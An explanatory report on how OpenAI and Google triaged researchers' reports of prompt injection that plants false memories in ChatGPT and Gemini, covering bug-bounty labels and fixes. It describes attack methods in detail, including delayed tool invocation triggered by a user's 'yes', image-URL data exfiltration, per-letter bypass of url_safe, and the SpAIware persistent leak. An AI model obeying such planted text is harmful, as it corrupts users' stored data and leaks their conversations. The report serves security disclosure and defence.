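# How AI companies classify reports of injected memories: safety issue or security vulnerability

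## How a report about an assistant's memory gets sorted

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot can store information about a user in long-term memory and use it in later conversations. This memory may hold a name, a diet, a current project or a standing instruction about how to answer. Since 2024, security researchers have shown that text in a document, image or web page can make an assistant save something its user never said. They have reported such cases to the companies, which have variously classified fairly similar reports as security flaws, safety problems with the model, low-risk abuse, or something the user should have watched for. The classification usually determines which team looks at the problem and whether anyone has to fix it.

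### How an assistant remembers

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the software around it has to supply the memory. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) found that OpenAI's first design for ChatGPT's memory used a tool named "bio". A tool is a function outside the model that the model triggers by writing a request in a set format. If a user asked ChatGPT to remember that they liked cookies, the model sent that information to the tool, which saved it as an entry. The entry was then included in the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's first message in each new conversation. Saving, changing or deleting an entry is a memory write.

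ChatGPT's memory has since become less like a list of notes. According to OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, the original saved memories came only from the current conversation and depended on strong cues, such as a direct request to remember. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that compiles what seems useful from past chats, and in 2026 it built a new memory system on that process. Memory may now draw on sources including past chats, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary leaves things out, so an unwanted memory is harder to spot than it was in a plain list.

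Other assistants and agents use other designs. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four routes by which an entry gets in:

- An explicit instruction tells the model to save something.
- A standing policy in the system prompt, often a vague one about saving relevant information, leads the model to judge that something is worth keeping.
- The software condenses a long conversation when space runs out or the session ends, and saves the result.
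- An agent turns a task it has just completed into a reusable procedure.

They argue that, for all of these routes, current systems lack a robust way to record where an entry came from. A line from a stranger's web page is stored beside a line the user typed, and the model later treats both as trusted background.

### How outside text becomes a memory

Prompt injection is the use of crafted text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. At first the typical attacker was a user typing into the chat box. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form. Without talking to the assistant, the attacker hides instructions in content that it will read on someone else's behalf, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them.

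That paper already contained a memory attack. The researchers built a test chat application on GPT-4, gave it a small store for notes, and exposed it to a hostile text. The model saved part of the attack in the store. After a reset the application behaved normally, until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then the injected instructions took hold again. (Their only effect was to make the assistant talk like a pirate.)

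The weakness behind this is hard to remove because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the stranger's document as one run of text, with no firm boundary between instructions and data. SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command, is a similar problem that web developers solved by passing commands and data separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 against expecting the same fix for prompt injection. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the agency as saying that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated".

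An attack on memory has three steps. First, untrusted content enters the conversation, perhaps because the user asks for a summary of a shared document. The content then causes a memory write, which is the memory injection itself (many authors call it memory poisoning). Later, in a different conversation, the software loads the entry and it takes effect, by which time the document may be gone. As Dash and colleagues point out, a memory injection has to succeed only once, unlike an ordinary injection, which has to be present every time it works.

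Attackers can make a memory write look like the result of a user's request. In delayed tool invocation, hidden text instructs the assistant to save the memory only after the user's next reply, such as "yes".

The effect in the last step can be a misleading answer or a leak. A leak needs an exfiltration channel, a route by which data gets from the assistant to the attacker. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) gives an image as the classic example. The assistant's reply includes an image whose web address contains private text, the user's browser fetches the image, and the attacker's server logs the text. Any tool that can make a web request can also serve as a channel. The channel and the memory write are separate weaknesses, and a company can fix either one without fixing the other.

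How well the whole chain works depends heavily on the model. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) embedded instructions in realistic documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, and measured how often models saved the planted entry across 700 pairs of document and planted goal. They then tested retrieval and use separately, in new conversations, on 400 of those goals. The entry was saved in up to 99.8% of trials on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi-K2.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in only 15 of the 200 trials meant to influence an agent's later actions. Once the software had retrieved a planted entry, agents took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. These figures reflect a determined attacker, because the researchers used one language model to write candidate texts and another to criticise the failures, and kept what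 worked.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security teams judge a flaw by which property of a system it breaks. *Information security*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives the usual definitions. Confidentiality means keeping access and disclosure within authorised limits. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". Availability means people can access the information reliably and in time.

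Suppose a web page makes an assistant save the claim that its user prefers a certain brand, and the assistant goes on recommending that brand for months. By the plain wording of the definition, this is a failure of integrity only, because a stranger has altered a record about the user. Confidentiality is intact because no outsider has read anything, and availability is intact because the assistant still runs and the user can still open the stored entries. Wiping a user's memories would also count under integrity, as destruction, though the user could fairly complain about availability too.

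Businesses already try to plant memories that favor their brands. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that over 60 days its researchers had found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make assistants remember a company as a trusted or preferred source. The companies had placed the prompts behind links and buttons that offered an AI summary of a page. The prompts appeared to be promotional and involved no data theft. Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many memories changed.

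An integrity-only report is still hard to rate. A reviewer can confirm a leak by looking at the private text on a server where it should not be. With a false memory, the reviewer has a wrong entry, which the user may be able to delete, and a prediction that it will cause bad answers later, in a product that sometimes gives bad answers anyway. The security researcher Johann Rehberger faced this problem in 2024, when OpenAI closed one of his reports as a "Model Safety Issue". In *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he objected that the flaw plainly damaged the integrity of stored memories and of every later conversation.

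### From submission to publication

Triage is a company's first sorting of a report. Many companies run a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for reports that meet its published rules, and some accept reports without paying. Practice varies, but Bugcrowd and HackerOne, which run such programmes for others, publish their procedures in some detail.

The researcher submits a description and a demonstration. Under Bugcrowd's *Managed Triage Guide* (2023), an engineer checks whether the programme's rules cover the product and the type of flaw, then whether anyone has already reported it, and then tries to reproduce it. Reproducing a flaw is especially hard with language models because the same input can give different results. Rehberger described one of his ways of triggering a memory write from a web page as flaky.

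The triager next chooses a category, which often decides which team gets the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and counted how often they listed each kind of AI flaw as eligible or ineligible. None of their categories is for memory, so a triager has to file a memory injection under something else. Flaws in system integrity were eligible in 5 of 6 mentions, prompt injection in 10 of 14, and harmful or insecure output in only 10 of 22. The same false memory could arguably fit any of these categories. The counts are small, but they suggest that a researcher does better to name the security property that broke than to describe the model's odd output.

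Then someone sets the severity. Bugcrowd grades reports from P1, the most urgent, to P5, based on both category and impact. The software company GitLab calculates a score under CVSS, a common scale for rating vulnerabilities, and opens an internal issue with a due date, according to *HackerOne Process* in its public handbook. Bugcrowd's engineers can recommend a priority, but the company that owns the product accepts the report, approves any payment and makes the fix. Payment rules for AI flaws are fairly new. Piao and colleagues found public reward information for these flaws in 33 bounty programmes. Of those, 20 used their ordinary price list, nine paid more than for most comparable traditional flaws, and four paid less.

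A fix for a memory injection might block the write, ask the user to confirm it, or close the exfiltration channel. Filters that look for commands help only partly, because Dash and colleagues found that existing defences against prompt injection miss planted text that reads as an ordinary fact rather than a command.

The last stages are closure and publication. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a long-standing US coordination centre, separates creating a fix from telling the public and from deploying it. The public has to be told about a flaw in installed software because customers must apply the update. A chat assistant runs on the company's own servers, so the company can change it overnight without telling anyone. This is convenient for users, but a repaired flaw may leave no public trace.

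### What the labels mean in practice

Five labels recur in reports about memory. Companies do not apply them uniformly, so the table gives the usual consequences.

| Label | Meaning | Fix | Payment | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerability | A flaw that lets an attacker break confidentiality, integrity or availability | Engineers receive it with a severity and often a deadline | Possible where a bounty covers the product | A security ticket, sometimes a public advisory |
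| Abuse risk | Google's term for a product feature that people can misuse, as distinct from a loophole that needs a fix | Safeguards may follow; the feature normally stays | Google rewards some reports | A dedicated reporting channel |
| Model-safety issue | Unwanted behaviour by the model | Retraining or filters, seldom with a date for the single report | Usually none, outside special safety programmes | A form or mailbox outside the security process |
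| Duplicate | Someone has already reported the flaw, or one fix covers both reports | Depends on the original report | Normally goes to the first reporter | Linked to the original |
| User responsibility | The company holds that the user chose to trust the content or approve the action | None, or a warning in the documentation | None | The company closes the report |

These labels are reasons, and they do not correspond exactly to the status a researcher sees on a ticket. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, "Resolved" means the flaw is gone, while "Informative" means the report is valid but needs no action, and companies often use it for a risk they have decided to accept. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* has a similar status, "Informational", for a problem that testers can reproduce but the company will not fix, though Bugcrowd counts it among the accepted reports. A duplicate on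 Bugcrowd inherits the original's status, so an early decision not to fix a memory flaw can carry over to every later report that a triager treats as the same problem.

The model-safety label reflects a disagreement about what a bug is. OpenAI's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, excluded model issues from the bounty because they were not standalone flaws that engineers could fix directly. This reasoning has some merit, since a bounty ticket assumes a defect that someone can close, and nobody can patch a model's tendency to follow text the way they would patch a faulty line of code. Piao and colleagues also describe the opposing view, which judges by outcome: if a command leaks private data, the company has a vulnerability, whatever mechanism let it through. For memory, the outcome view seems stronger, at least where the company could put a confirmation step between the model and the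 store, because that step is ordinary software that engineers can change without touching the model.

### What evidence exists

Few of the tickets are public, so most of what outsiders know about a case comes from the researcher's own timeline, which typically gives the date of the report, the company's replies and the date of any fix. Willison reviewed the posts that Rehberger published daily in the first half of August 2025 and noted that each included such a timeline, and that in many cases the vendor had not fixed the problem after 90 or 120 days. These timelines are good evidence that a company closed a report and of the label it used, but weaker evidence of its reasons, because the company's reply may be only a sentence long. The published cases probably also overstate how often companies refuse reports, because researchers have more reason to write about a refusal than about a problem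 that the company paid for and fixed without dispute.

The companies' published rules supply some of the missing information, but ten of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied ran private programmes whose scope only invited researchers could see. Practice can also differ from the rules. Cursor, which makes coding software, had patched an AI flaw that began with prompt injection, even though its policy did not mention AI flaws. Most of the remaining information comes from short statements to the press or to the researcher, which tend to give the outcome without the severity score or which team decided.

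## OpenAI, 2024: one flaw reported twice

In May 2024 Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a stranger's document could write to ChatGPT's memory, and OpenAI closed the report as a model-safety issue. In June he reported the same memory write again, combined with a way to copy the user's conversations to a server he controlled. OpenAI's September fix blocked the copying but not the memory write. Because the researcher, product and underlying flaw were the same both times, comparing the reports shows fairly clearly what influenced OpenAI's triage.

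### The May report

Rehberger tried three ways of getting outside text into a chat and described them on Embrace The Red. One used Connected Apps, a feature new at the time that let users refer to files in Google Drive or Microsoft OneDrive. He wrote a Google document listing false facts about the user. When he referred to it in a chat, ChatGPT saved each item as a memory and used these memories in a new conversation. An uploaded image containing instructions also worked. He could plant dozens of memories at once, and could also make ChatGPT delete everything it had stored.

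Injecting memories through web browsing was harder. ChatGPT fetched Rehberger's test page but did not call the memory tool, and he suspected at first that OpenAI had built a real security control, such as a rule that disables tools once outside content enters the conversation. He ruled this out after chaining the memory write to another tool call worked two or three times. He concluded that the protection was probably in the model layer, perhaps a second model that looked for instructions in the text. In a follow-up post, Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, he reported that after some rewording the web route worked close to 100% of the time for both adding and deleting memories.

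ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" message with its reply, and the user could click on it to see the change. But the message appeared after the memory was saved, and a user who had just asked for a summary of a document might well not check it. Rehberger recommended that ChatGPT let the user decide before it calls a tool in a chat that contains untrusted content, always ask before deleting all memories, and limit how many entries it can save at once. He also did not understand why OpenAI had given browsing some protection but images and connected documents none.

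### An older leak and a partial repair

The June report relied on a leak that Rehberger had first reported more than a year earlier. ChatGPT would display an image from any web address, even if the address contained private text. He emailed OpenAI about it in early April 2023, since the company had no bug bounty yet. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he recalls that there was little interest in fixing it. He reported the same problem in Bing Chat to Microsoft, which fixed it in May 2023 with a Content-Security-Policy, a header that limits which sites the browser can load content from.

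OpenAI made its first repair in December 2023, and Rehberger examined how it worked in an Embrace The Red post, *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. When a reply contained an image, the ChatGPT web page first sent the image's address to an OpenAI checking service called url_safe, and loaded the image only if the service classified the address as safe. OpenAI did not explain how the service classified addresses. Rehberger set up one address for each of the 36 letters and digits. Nine passed, which was enough to spell out "hi" to his server with a separate request for each letter. In a short comment on the post, with the same title, Willison (2023) welcomed the measure but found it a bit weird that OpenAI had not simply blocked all images from outside domains.

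The bigger gap was that the check depended on the client, meaning the web page or app on the user's device. OpenAI's server made the judgement, but only if the client requested it. Otherwise, the client just loaded the image. OpenAI therefore had to build the step into each app separately, and in December 2023 the iOS app did not have it. Rehberger guessed that OpenAI had chosen this design to keep replies streaming quickly, and he suggested moving the check entirely to the server, where it would cover every client. In 2024 he found that the macOS and Android apps had also shipped without the check.

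### The June report and the September fix

Rehberger called the combined attack SpAIware and published it in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The user opens a hostile web page or document with the ChatGPT app for macOS. Its text makes ChatGPT save a memory, as in May, but the new memory is a standing instruction to add an image, which can be invisible, to later replies and copy the conversation into the image's address. The app loads the image without checking url_safe, and the attacker's server records what the user typed and what ChatGPT answered.

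Before ChatGPT had memory, this kind of leak ended with the conversation that contained the injected text. With memory, ChatGPT loaded the instruction into every new chat, so the leak continued until the user found and deleted the memory entry. By June, OpenAI already knew about both weaknesses but had not yet seen them demonstrated together.

OpenAI fixed the problem in version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app, and Rehberger disclosed the attack at a conference on September 20. The Hacker News reported that OpenAI had extended memory to free users at the start of September. The fix added url_safe to the apps that had lacked it, so they checked image addresses in replies and did not load suspicious ones. Rehberger names macOS and iOS in *AI Domination*, a later post on Embrace The Red, but gives no date for Android.

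Rehberger's September post said that OpenAI had not fixed the memory write and that a website or document "can still invoke the memory tool to store arbitrary memories". In early October 2024 he reported a working example to OpenAI, in which a page on the code-sharing site GitHub planted a memory that made ChatGPT fetch new instructions from the attacker whenever a conversation began. By then he had also found ways around url_safe, and other researchers found more later. His recommendations again included asking the user before saving a memory.

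OpenAI's description of the current check also separates the leak from the injection. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), ChatGPT now automatically loads only exact addresses that an independent crawler has already seen on the public web. An address newly made up to hold a user's private text will normally fail this check. The check was never meant to stop a page from writing to memory, and OpenAI adds that it does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

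In Rehberger's timeline, OpenAI closed his May report and received his report of the data theft in June. Fox News instead reported that he brought his finding to OpenAI in May and that the company took it seriously. The timeline is the better source because Rehberger sent both reports. Fox News also reported that the new app version encrypted conversations, but encryption would not stop an app from sending text out in an image address. The timeline omits the label, severity and reward, if any, that OpenAI gave the June report, so outsiders do not know whether OpenAI formally classified it as a security vulnerability, although they know the company fixed the leak.

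### Two readings of a planted memory

After the closure, Rehberger kept arguing that the May finding was an integrity flaw and therefore a security vulnerability. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, which he wrote explicitly to dispute the model-safety label, he planted a memory that made ChatGPT refuse every request in every new chat until the user removed the entry. No data left the account. The demonstration was well chosen because a reviewer can confirm in a minute that an assistant has stopped answering, but cannot confirm the harm from a false fact as quickly.

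Rehberger (2024) later sorted his prompt injection findings by the security property they break, in *Trust No AI*. He put SpAIware under confidentiality and the refusal attack under availability, and listed no memory attack under integrity. In the integrity section, he observed that vendors have settled on the same mitigation, a notice that the output is untrustworthy and that AI makes mistakes. Such a notice is reasonable for a wrong reply, but it does much less for an altered record, because a user who sees an entry in their own profile has some reason to think it came from them.

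OpenAI does not appear to have published its reasons for closing the May report. Rehberger wrote that he would like to understand the decision better. Al-Sibai asked the company about the memory flaw for the Futurism article *You Can Insert False Memories Into ChatGPT, Researcher Finds*, but had no answer at publication. In the statement that Fox News carried, OpenAI called prompt injection "an area of ongoing research". It said that it responds to new techniques with defences in the model, through "instruction hierarchy" (training a model to prioritise some sources of instructions over others), or in the application. The statement did not explain why only one of the two reports was a security matter.

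The rules of OpenAI's bug bounty are the best guide to its thinking. OpenAI (2023) announced the programme on April 11, 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes the rules, which placed issues with the content of prompts and responses strictly out of scope unless they had an "additional directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope service". OpenAI's stated reason was that model-safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It asked people to report such issues through a separate form. OpenAI may have changed this wording before May 2024, but Piao and colleagues found much the same reasoning in the policy when they wrote their 2025 paper.

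Under those rules the label is defensible. The memory tool worked as designed by saving what the model sent it. The failure was in the model, where no single patch could correct it. The user was notified, could delete the entry and could turn memory off. No data left the account in the May demonstration. Rehberger acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes calls tools at random and that nobody should trust a language model's output even when there is no attacker, so a wrong memory is not in itself evidence of an intrusion. The label also doesn't seem to have meant that OpenAI was ignoring the problem, because it had apparently already hardened browsing. A confirmation step would have had drawbacks too. OpenAI argues in its 2026 post on links that frequent warnings can train people to click through them without thinking, and the same could happen with a prompt that appeared every time ChatGPT tried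 to save a memory.

This defence is weakest where it claims there was nothing specific to fix. By mid-2024 OpenAI already had a confirmation step for other tools. Makers of custom GPTs, which are tailored versions of ChatGPT that can call outside services, could mark an action as consequential so that ChatGPT asked the user before taking it. OpenAI could have added a similar step for memory, used only when a chat contained outside content. A hurried user might still have approved a bad entry, but the step would have stopped many memories from being saved without the user's approval, with little interruption to ordinary use.

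The examples of excluded issues also don't fit this flaw well. BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* reproduces the 2023 list, which includes jailbreaks, getting the model to say bad things or write malicious code, and getting it to pretend to know secrets. In these cases the person typing provokes the model, and no outsider changes somebody else's stored data. ChatGPT was in scope, including OpenAI's browsing plugin and "all other functionality", according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI launched a bug bounty program*, so a memory feature added later would seem to be in scope too. Rehberger has the stronger argument about what kind of flaw this was, though a triager working from the 2023 text could in good faith have decided otherwise.

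In his follow-up on browsing, he also asked vendors to document their trust boundaries, meaning the points where software stops treating content as trusted, so that a researcher could tell an accepted risk from an unintended flaw. This would have been useful whichever side was right.

### From a wrong entry to a stolen conversation

Rehberger's June report used the same memory write as his May report but added a leak that a reviewer could verify. The bounty's exception for verifiable security impact closely fits the leak, but not a false belief about the user's age. One could therefore predict both of OpenAI's responses from the 2023 rules, though nobody outside the company knows whether the triager applied them.

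The June report also described a problem that was easy to fix. OpenAI had been running url_safe on the web since December 2023, so it only had to add an existing check to the macOS app. It might have done this even without the memory attack, because it had known about the image leak since April 2023. Since the June report involved both greater harm and an easier fix, the two reports alone are not enough to tell which mattered more.

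Another report from June 2024 suggests that demonstrating a leak was not always enough. Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, hid instructions in a long piece of code that a victim might paste into ChatGPT. To stop ChatGPT from putting private data into web addresses, OpenAI let it open only addresses that already appeared in the prompt. Schwartzman got around this by supplying a separate address for each age range and having ChatGPT open the one that matched the user. The attacker could then tell the user's age range from which address ChatGPT opened. A slower version could send a postal code digit by digit, up to ten characters per prompt. Schwartzman argued that memory made the problem worse, because one injection could tell ChatGPT to save personal details whenever they came up, and a second could collect them weeks later.

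Schwartzman reported this through OpenAI's Bugcrowd programme, which judged it not applicable. MITRE, the US organisation that runs the public CVE list of known vulnerabilities, replied that it could not issue an identifier for a web application that customers do not control. IPA, a Japanese government agency that handles vulnerability reports, said it could do nothing because OpenAI's terms of use, roughly speaking, made the user solely responsible for ChatGPT's input and output.

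Both researchers had shown private data reaching an outside server, but Schwartzman's attack leaked a few characters at a time and required the victim to paste in the text. Stopping it completely would probably have meant restricting ChatGPT's ability to open links, which people used, although Schwartzman thought a temporary block would be easy. Rehberger's attack leaked whole conversations indefinitely, and OpenAI already had the software to stop it. Any of these differences could explain the different result, but the case suggests that proving a leak isn't always enough to get a report accepted.

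OpenAI's later policy on assigning CVE identifiers (OpenAI, 2025) covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software and data, and excludes model-safety problems that concern "behavior or content". Because an outsider has altered stored data through the model's behaviour, a planted memory fits both descriptions, and the policy does not quite settle how to classify it. In 2026 OpenAI opened a separate bounty for safety issues. The CVE policy also generally reserves identifiers for flaws in software that OpenAI distributes, rather than flaws on its servers. If it had applied in 2024, the missing check in the macOS app could have received a public CVE record. The memory write generally could not have, even if OpenAI had agreed with Rehberger on how to classify it, because it was a flaw in the hosted service.

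## Google and Gemini: from a low-risk rating to a reward category

In December 2024 Rehberger reported to Google that a document could plant false memories in Gemini. Google classified the problem as an abuse risk and rated both its likelihood and its impact as low. Over the following months Google also applied the abuse label to two reports about leaks of Gemini's stored memories, but it paid for both and changed the product, so the label alone did not determine how Google handled a report. Ten months after Rehberger's report, Google opened a reward programme for AI flaws that covers persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment, a description that fits a planted memory well.

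### A block that lasted one turn

By late 2023 Google had protected Gemini against the simplest form of this kind of attack. Rehberger noticed the protection that November, when the assistant was still called Bard, and described it in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*. During an attack, for example when it analysed a hostile image, the assistant would call its tools for flights, hotels and YouTube, but not the Workspace tool, which opens the user's email and documents. Gemini apparently did not use its more sensitive tools in a turn (one user message and the assistant's reply) when it read untrusted content.

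Delayed tool invocation gets around this because the planted instruction takes effect only in a later turn, after Gemini has finished reading the outside content. In Rehberger's test, an email contained an instruction to search the user's Google Drive for a document about cats. When the user made another request, Gemini found the document and printed its text in the chat.

Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue, but Rehberger could not tell how it planned to respond. He considered the impact limited for now, because Google had already fixed a leak through images and there was no other obvious way to leak the document's text. He warned that the impact would be high if somebody found another leak, or if Google gave Gemini a tool that could write content.

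### The December 2024 report

Gemini's long-term memory, which Google calls saved info, was such a tool. At the time, only subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid version, could use it. Rehberger subscribed for a month and found that the same-turn protection seemed to cover memory too. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how he got past it.

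He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Hidden text in the document made Gemini add a conditional instruction to the summary to save certain details about the user, and end with an offer to tell the user more about Einstein. Gemini saved the details if the user answered "yes", "sure" or "no", so even declining the offer triggered the save. When later asked the user's age, Gemini relied on the planted entry, which listed it as 102.

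In its ticket, Google rated the abuse-related risk low in likelihood and impact, but said the product team might still decide to fix the issue. Google explained the rating in a statement to the news site Ars Technica, which Slashdot reprinted in *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*. It considered the likelihood low because an attacker would have to trick the user into summarising a malicious document and then into triggering the planted text. It considered the impact low because memory "has limited impact on a user session". Google also did not regard the attack as a scalable way to abuse the product.

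Rehberger accepted part of this. He called the attack a bit of social engineering and acknowledged that Gemini displays a message with a link to the saved info page whenever it saves something. But he thought getting someone to continue a conversation was probably not difficult, and he argued that the effect on an individual user could still be significant. In a comment that Slashdot also carries, he compared the problem to memory corruption in ordinary computing. An assistant with a corrupted memory might withhold information, avoid certain subjects or misinform its user. The comparison is loose, because corrupting a computer's memory can let an attacker take over a program, whereas a false entry in saved info only adds text for Gemini to read.

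Google's argument about probability is reasonable for the attack Rehberger demonstrated. Getting a particular person to upload a particular file to Gemini takes some effort, although he suggested that email attachments and shared Google documents might also work. The argument about impact is weaker because it covers only the harm in one session. Saved info is meant to influence all later sessions, and a small distortion matters more when it is repeated in each of them.

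### What counts as an abuse risk

Google's Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program rewarded reports of abuse risks, meaning features open to misuse rather than loopholes to fix. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* in effect in early 2025 called for protections against exploiting such features at scale.

One of the company's examples is raising or lowering a business's Google Maps rating with many fake reviews that Google's systems fail to detect. Another is a social app that lets people look up their contacts but doesn't limit the number of lookups, so a spammer can use it to build a database. In both cases the feature works as designed, and people cause harm by using it at high volume.

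A planted memory does not fit this pattern well, since one memory write is enough to affect one person for months. Rehberger also bypassed a control that Google had built to keep untrusted documents from reaching the memory tool, which looks more like exploiting a loophole than misusing a feature. But a user might legitimately answer "yes" to have something saved, so Google could not simply stop Gemini from acting on short replies. The confirmation step that Rehberger recommended is also the sort of protection that Google has in mind for abuse risks. The label is therefore arguable, and it did not rule out a fix.

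The rating determined the reward. Google scored each abuse report for probability and impact and set the payment by combining the two.

| Probability | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Hall of Fame credit |

A report that scored high on both scales could earn up to $13,337, and one that scored medium on both earned $1,337. A report that scored low on both earned public credit but no money. Rehberger's report presumably fell into this last group, since Google rated it "Low/Low", but neither he nor Google mentioned a reward, and he submitted the report some months before the date of this version of the rules. If he had persuaded Google to raise either score by one step, he would have received between $100 and $500 under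 these rules.

Google's notes on the table help to explain the low scores. Impact depends on the potential for privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, and on how many users are at risk. Only paying subscribers had access to the saved info feature when Rehberger tested it, so fewer users were at risk. Probability depends on what the attacker needs beforehand and on how likely the victim is to discover the attack, so the message Gemini displays would have lowered the probability score. The integrity of stored data is not a separate factor, although a reviewer could count it as other harm.

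### Was the injection invisible?

The same rules list AI flaws that qualify for the programme. One entry comes close to describing memory injection, as it covers any prompt injection that is invisible to the victim and changes the state of the victim's account or assets. The list goes back to criteria that Google (2023) published in October of that year, more than a year before Rehberger's report.

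Saved info belongs to the user's account, so a planted entry clearly changes the account's state. The report meets the criterion if "invisible" applies only to the hostile text in the document, but probably does not if it applies to the whole sequence. The document concealed the attacker's instructions, and a user who asked for a summary because they had not read it would not have seen them. But Gemini repeated the conditional instruction in the middle of its summary, where a careful reader could have noticed it, and then announced the memory write.

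Either way, the criterion does not contradict the rating. Google based rewards for in-scope AI flaws on probability and impact, so a report could qualify and still earn nothing. Its rules put hallucinations, jailbreaks and false statements in a user's own session out of scope and sent them to a separate channel. OpenAI had closed Rehberger's similar report about ChatGPT on similar grounds, but Google did not apply its exclusion to the Gemini report. It assessed the report under its reward programme and scored it low.

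### The same label for leaked memories

Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes three flaws in Gemini products that the security company reported between December 2024 and April 2025. Two could leak existing entries in saved info, but none planted new ones. Google's handling of these two confidentiality flaws is a useful comparison.

The clearest case involved Gemini's ability to open web pages. Google had already blocked the familiar ways of leaking data, so Gemini no longer loaded images from an attacker's server or displayed ordinary links to it. According to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, the researchers instead got Gemini to open a page on their server with the user's saved information in the web address. The server recorded the information, and Gemini did not have to display anything suspicious. The researchers demonstrated this with a test prompt, so a real attacker would also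 have needed a way to get the instruction into someone else's conversation.

Tenable reported this on April 16, 2025. Google classified it as an abuse risk the next day, rated its severity S2 on June 5, awarded a bounty on June 12 and announced a fix on June 18. The fix stopped injected instructions from sending data out through the browsing tool but did not address whether outside text could write to saved info. OpenAI's fix for ChatGPT the year before had also blocked a way to send data out.

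The other leak began with a Gemini feature that used people's past Google searches to personalise answers. In Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025), a hostile web page made the visitor's browser add searches to their history. These searches contained instructions, which Gemini later treated as the user's own. When the user typed a trigger word, Gemini displayed a link with the user's saved information in the address, and clicking it sent that information to the attacker. Of Tenable's three attacks, this one comes closest to memory injection, because the attacker's text was stored in a record about the user and took effect in a later conversation.

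Google again classified the report as abuse within a day, and it awarded a bounty on April 10, six days after the report. It rolled back the model behind the feature, but in July it was still asking for more time to work on mitigations. Tenable published on July 25. Unlike the change to the browsing tool, the rollback also addressed the route the injection used, at least for a while.

These two reports had the same label as Rehberger's but a different result. The reason is more likely to be that private data left the account than that the attacks needed less user interaction. The search attack needed the victim to visit a page, open Gemini, type the trigger word and click a link, which is at least as much as Rehberger's attack required. Scale may have mattered too, because one web page can tamper with the search history of everyone who visits it, whereas each of Rehberger's victims would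 have had to upload the document. Google has not published its scores for either leak, and Tenable did not say how much it received.

Google received Tenable's remaining report on December 19, 2024, the same month as Rehberger's. It concerned Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps Google Cloud customers interpret their system logs. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how an attacker could send a customer's service a request containing hidden instructions, which the service recorded in its log. When the customer asked Gemini to explain the entry, the answer included the attacker's phishing link. Google awarded a bounty on February 6, 2025, and fixed the problem by no longer displaying clickable links in log summaries.

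This attack also relied on phishing, the first reason Google gave for considering the memory attack improbable. But the delivery differed, because an attacker could write to the logs without an account, and Tenable pointed out that an attacker could send the same text to every public-facing service on Google Cloud. That difference matters to a triager estimating exploitation at scale, though it has little to do with how badly an individual victim is harmed.

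### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

Google received a much broader report on February 22, 2025. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) studied what an attacker could do to a Gemini user by sending an email or a calendar invitation. In most of the demonstrations, the attacker put a hostile instruction in the title of an invitation. When the victim asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the title and followed the instruction, often only after the victim had said "thanks". Most of the more serious attacks used Rehberger's delayed tool invocation.

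They list 14 scenarios in five classes:

- Short-term context poisoning changes what Gemini tells the user in the current conversation, for example to insult them or send them to a phishing site.
- Long-term memory poisoning writes to saved info.
- Tool misuse turns a tool against its owner, as when the calendar tool deletes an event.
- Automatic agent invocation uses text from one service to control another. A calendar entry can open the windows of a smart home.
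- Automatic app invocation starts other programs on an Android phone, such as Zoom, which then streams video of the user to the attacker.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair did not demonstrate memory poisoning themselves. On the project's website, they credit Rehberger and explain that they included this class for completeness. They did score it, using a method adapted from a car cybersecurity standard, so their rating can be compared with Google's "Low/Low".

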